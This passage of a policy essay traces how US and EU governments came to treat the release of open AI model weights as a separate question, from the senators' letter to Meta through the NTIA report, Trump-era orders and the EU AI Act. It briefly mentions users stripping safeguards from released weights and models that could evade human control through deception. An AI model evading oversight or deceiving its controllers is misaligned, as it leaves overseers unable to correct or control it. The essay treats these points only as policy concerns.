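Option value may matter less to the final decision than ordinary disagreements about costs and benefits. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but option value was considerably less important than questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. The same is true in the worked example, where reducing the added damage from 200 to 50 raises the value of releasing now by 12, more than the entire option value of 7.6.

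Brooks himself would accept some checks before release. He writes that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations, share the findings with public testing bodies, and document how they accounted for known and foreseeable risks. He proposes this for both closed and open models, though getting the results before release matters more for open ones.

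## How did governments come to treat weight release as a separate question?

Weight release became a separate question for the US government in 2023. Two senators raised it with Meta in June, and President Biden devoted a section of an executive order to it in October. US officials have since accepted that nobody can recall published weights. But neither the United States nor the European Union has concluded that published weights must generally meet a higher standard than hosted models.

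A rule adopts the argument that release cannot be undone only if that is its reason for demanding more before weights become public. Lawmakers may treat weights separately for other reasons, such as sparing small developers some paperwork or helping their country's models spread abroad.

### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The two led the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta had protected the model so lightly that it should have expected the weights to spread.

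Their main concern was control after release. They wrote that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, but that a model like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They limited the comparison to the current stage of the technology. They also acknowledged that open access helps outsiders find and fix flaws, and might keep a few companies from dominating the field.

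The senators' letter came a month before *Frontier AI Regulation*. The letter's footnotes cite news stories, a Europol report and Meta's own documents, but none of the research on release decisions. The senators' staff may have heard the argument from researchers or worked it out from the leak.

As evidence of danger, the senators reported that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone posed as a son who needed money, while ChatGPT refused to write it. This showed that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but it is poor evidence that the leak added much harm, since a fraudster can write such a note without help.

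The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the model since. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own computers, and whether it had a policy on when a model should not be available to the public. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data.

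Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the letter "a threat made to open source" in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. He thought open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and some software companies see it as competition. The letter had no legal force, and six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted the licence.

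### A protest and a reply

On 29 September 2023, the day Seger and colleagues submitted their paper on open-sourcing, protesters at Meta's San Francisco office urged the company to stop publishing model weights. They called the practice "irreversible proliferation", according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The organiser, Holly Elmore, complained that Meta, unlike other leading laboratories, planned to keep releasing weights.

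The call to join, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, argued mainly that anyone with the weights could remove a model's safety measures, and that Meta's later models would have more dangerous abilities. The protesters also wanted Meta to take responsibility for harm caused by its AI.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)* objected to the claim that Meta's existing models were "fundamentally unsafe". The commenter thought these models were far less dangerous than the systems that worry most people in AI safety, and suggested protesting against Meta's release policy because of what future models might do. That is a better argument, because a harmless model does no lasting damage even if its release can't be undone.

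IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* also reported the opposing view, that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. At the end of October, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a statement in support of openness, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier, ministers from France and Taiwan, and Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had published a replica of GPT-2 in 2019.

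They argued that, for AI safety, "openness is an antidote, not a poison". They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They wanted openness to help independent researchers study the risks, regulators monitor large systems, and new companies enter the field. They also feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power.

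The signatories did not discuss recalling released models. Scrutiny can find flaws, but they did not explain how a fix would reach people who preferred the flawed version. They said openly that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release and manage open models, which may be why they avoided the subject.

### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed the order on 30 October, the same week Britain hosted world leaders at the AI Safety Summit. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called the week "an important moment" in the debate.

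Section 4.6 of the order concerns "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights (Federal Register, 2023). The order defines dual-use foundation models as general models with at least tens of billions of weights that are very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, which is sensible because users who have the weights can remove those safeguards.

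According to the section, publishing weights can do a great deal for innovation but also endangers security, for example because users can strip out a model's safeguards. Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics and others, and send him a report with recommendations within 270 days. The consultation had to cover fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, the benefits for research (including safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

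Section 4.6 treats weights as a separate subject, but it neither restricts their release nor mentions that a release is irreversible. Consulting first was reasonable when the government knew so little, but any weights that companies published during those 270 days would stay public whatever the report recommended.

Another section of the order did require companies developing such models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, who held the weights, and how the weights were protected. The order did not require them to keep the weights private.

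Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The larger figure was already in the first version of *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, before the order was issued. Anderljung and colleagues described it in a footnote as probably more computing than anyone had yet used to train a model, and also considered using it as a trigger for regulation.

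The number alone is weak evidence that the paper influenced the order, because it is round and the paper took it from somebody else's estimate. The wording is better evidence, because both texts describe models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, aid offensive cyber operations, or evade human control through deception and obfuscation. The order leaves out the paper's other example, personalised disinformation. Whoever drafted the order had probably read the paper or something that shared its language.

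The order did not take up the paper's particular concern about weights. It left out the paper's suggestion of some requirements for open models below the threshold, and the paper's warning about discovering too late that a model should not have spread. That warning was already in a footnote to the paper's July version.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation. It asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Mozilla (2024) describes a joint letter in which Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, urged the government to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla also planned to challenge claims about "unknown unknown" security risks, on which the case for waiting depends heavily.

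NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) addresses irreversibility directly. It cites Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI published as a torrent, as an example of weights that no one can control.

NTIA wrote that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed", but added that this was true of "all digital data in the Internet age". On this view, permanence does not distinguish weights from a leaked database or a published computer virus. A special rule for weights would need another reason, such as evidence that a model was unusually dangerous.

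The agency concluded that restrictions would work best on models not yet released. It also wanted officials to ask how much risk a future model would add to the risk from models already public. This is the right question for a single decision, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

NTIA advised the government not to restrict weights for the time being, although it also recognized that evidence of danger "might arise only after" a model's release, which could be a reason to hold back the most capable models until more was known. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and thought a ban would obstruct the research needed to decide whether they were justified. A ban would also not bind other countries, and some commenters believed it would violate the constitutional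 right to free speech.

NTIA also appealed to option value, but it wanted to preserve the government's ability to restrict some classes of weights later, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted developers to preserve their ability to withhold a particular model. The government keeps its option by waiting, but a developer loses the option to withhold a model once it publishes the weights.

NTIA proposed an early warning system. Open models tend to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years, so officials could study the closed models and act before open ones caught up. The agency called this interval the "policymaking runway".

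The idea is good if the government can act in time. By Raschka's measure, the leading open model was 93 days behind in December 2026. Biden's order had allowed nearly three times that long for the report alone. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of the risks.

An appendix gives an example of how officials might decide when to act on the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. They would consider how much expertise the person still needed and how hard the materials were to get:

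| Who could make the weapon with the model's help | Materials | Options to consider |
|---|---|---|
| someone with a specialised doctorate | heavily regulated | do nothing |
| someone with a specialised master's degree | no legal restrictions | restrict certain models or the materials |
| an average person | heavily regulated | restrict certain models |

NTIA offered this as an illustration, not as a set of recommended thresholds. But it shows that officials could sometimes control a dangerous material instead of a model, and such a control still works after the weights are public.

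NTIA came closest to adopting the argument when it recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their weights became widely available. Test results would then have come before the irreversible step of release. But the agency gave more prominence to its support for openness. In the fact sheet it issued with the report on 30 July, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "in support of" making powerful models' key components widely available.

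### US policy since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. It had lasted less than fifteen months. Howard had warned in 2023 that the effects of regulation might be impossible to undo, but this order was easy to revoke. An act of Congress would have been harder to repeal. The revocation did not affect the weights that companies had published while the order was in force.

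In July 2025 the administration endorsed open models. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) left the decision whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and told the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It noted that some businesses and agencies cannot send sensitive data to a model's host, and that academics often need the weights. It also said there was "geostrategic value" in American models becoming standards abroad. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

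If anything, irreversibility helps this strategy, because a foreign company has more reason to build on an American model that the US government cannot switch off.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The government would assess the models for risks to cybersecurity and national security. Officials discussed the details with leading AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the scheme covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that open models from American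 companies were exempt.

The scheme tests only the models that a company could still withdraw, which is the reverse of what the argument from irreversibility implies it should do. NTIA's idea of early warning is a possible defence. American open models were well behind the best closed ones, so tests on closed models might reveal a dangerous ability before any American open model had it. The defence fails once an open model catches up, which is when testing before release would matter most.

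Xinhua's Chinese-language report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if they made a breakthrough. Such a review could stop the release of a later model, but it would come too late for one that people had already downloaded.

These details come from people familiar with the scheme. The administration had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear, among other things, which models the scheme covered. Enthusiasm for open weights has also had limits. In August, the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

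The government can also intervene through export controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours because Anthropic hosted the models.

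### The EU AI Act and the International AI Safety Report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats open models separately mainly to spare their developers some work. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the technical documentation that the law requires of other developers.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are formally the same for open and closed models, but in practice a developer of open weights may have to do more before release because it cannot rely on changing the model later.

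The lawmakers acknowledge in a recital, a passage that explains the law but imposes no duties, that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release. They therefore consider it especially important for regulators to hear early about models that developers plan to publish. They use this mild version of the argument from irreversibility to support early notice rather than a stricter test.

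The Act also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Only a developer that hosts its own model can be sure of complying with a recall.

The countries at Britain's summit in November 2023 also backed a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. It also says these models have large benefits for research and business, particularly for people with fewer resources. The report does not recommend particular policies, so governments that accept that open-weight models cannot be recalled still have to decide whether this justifies a stricter rule.
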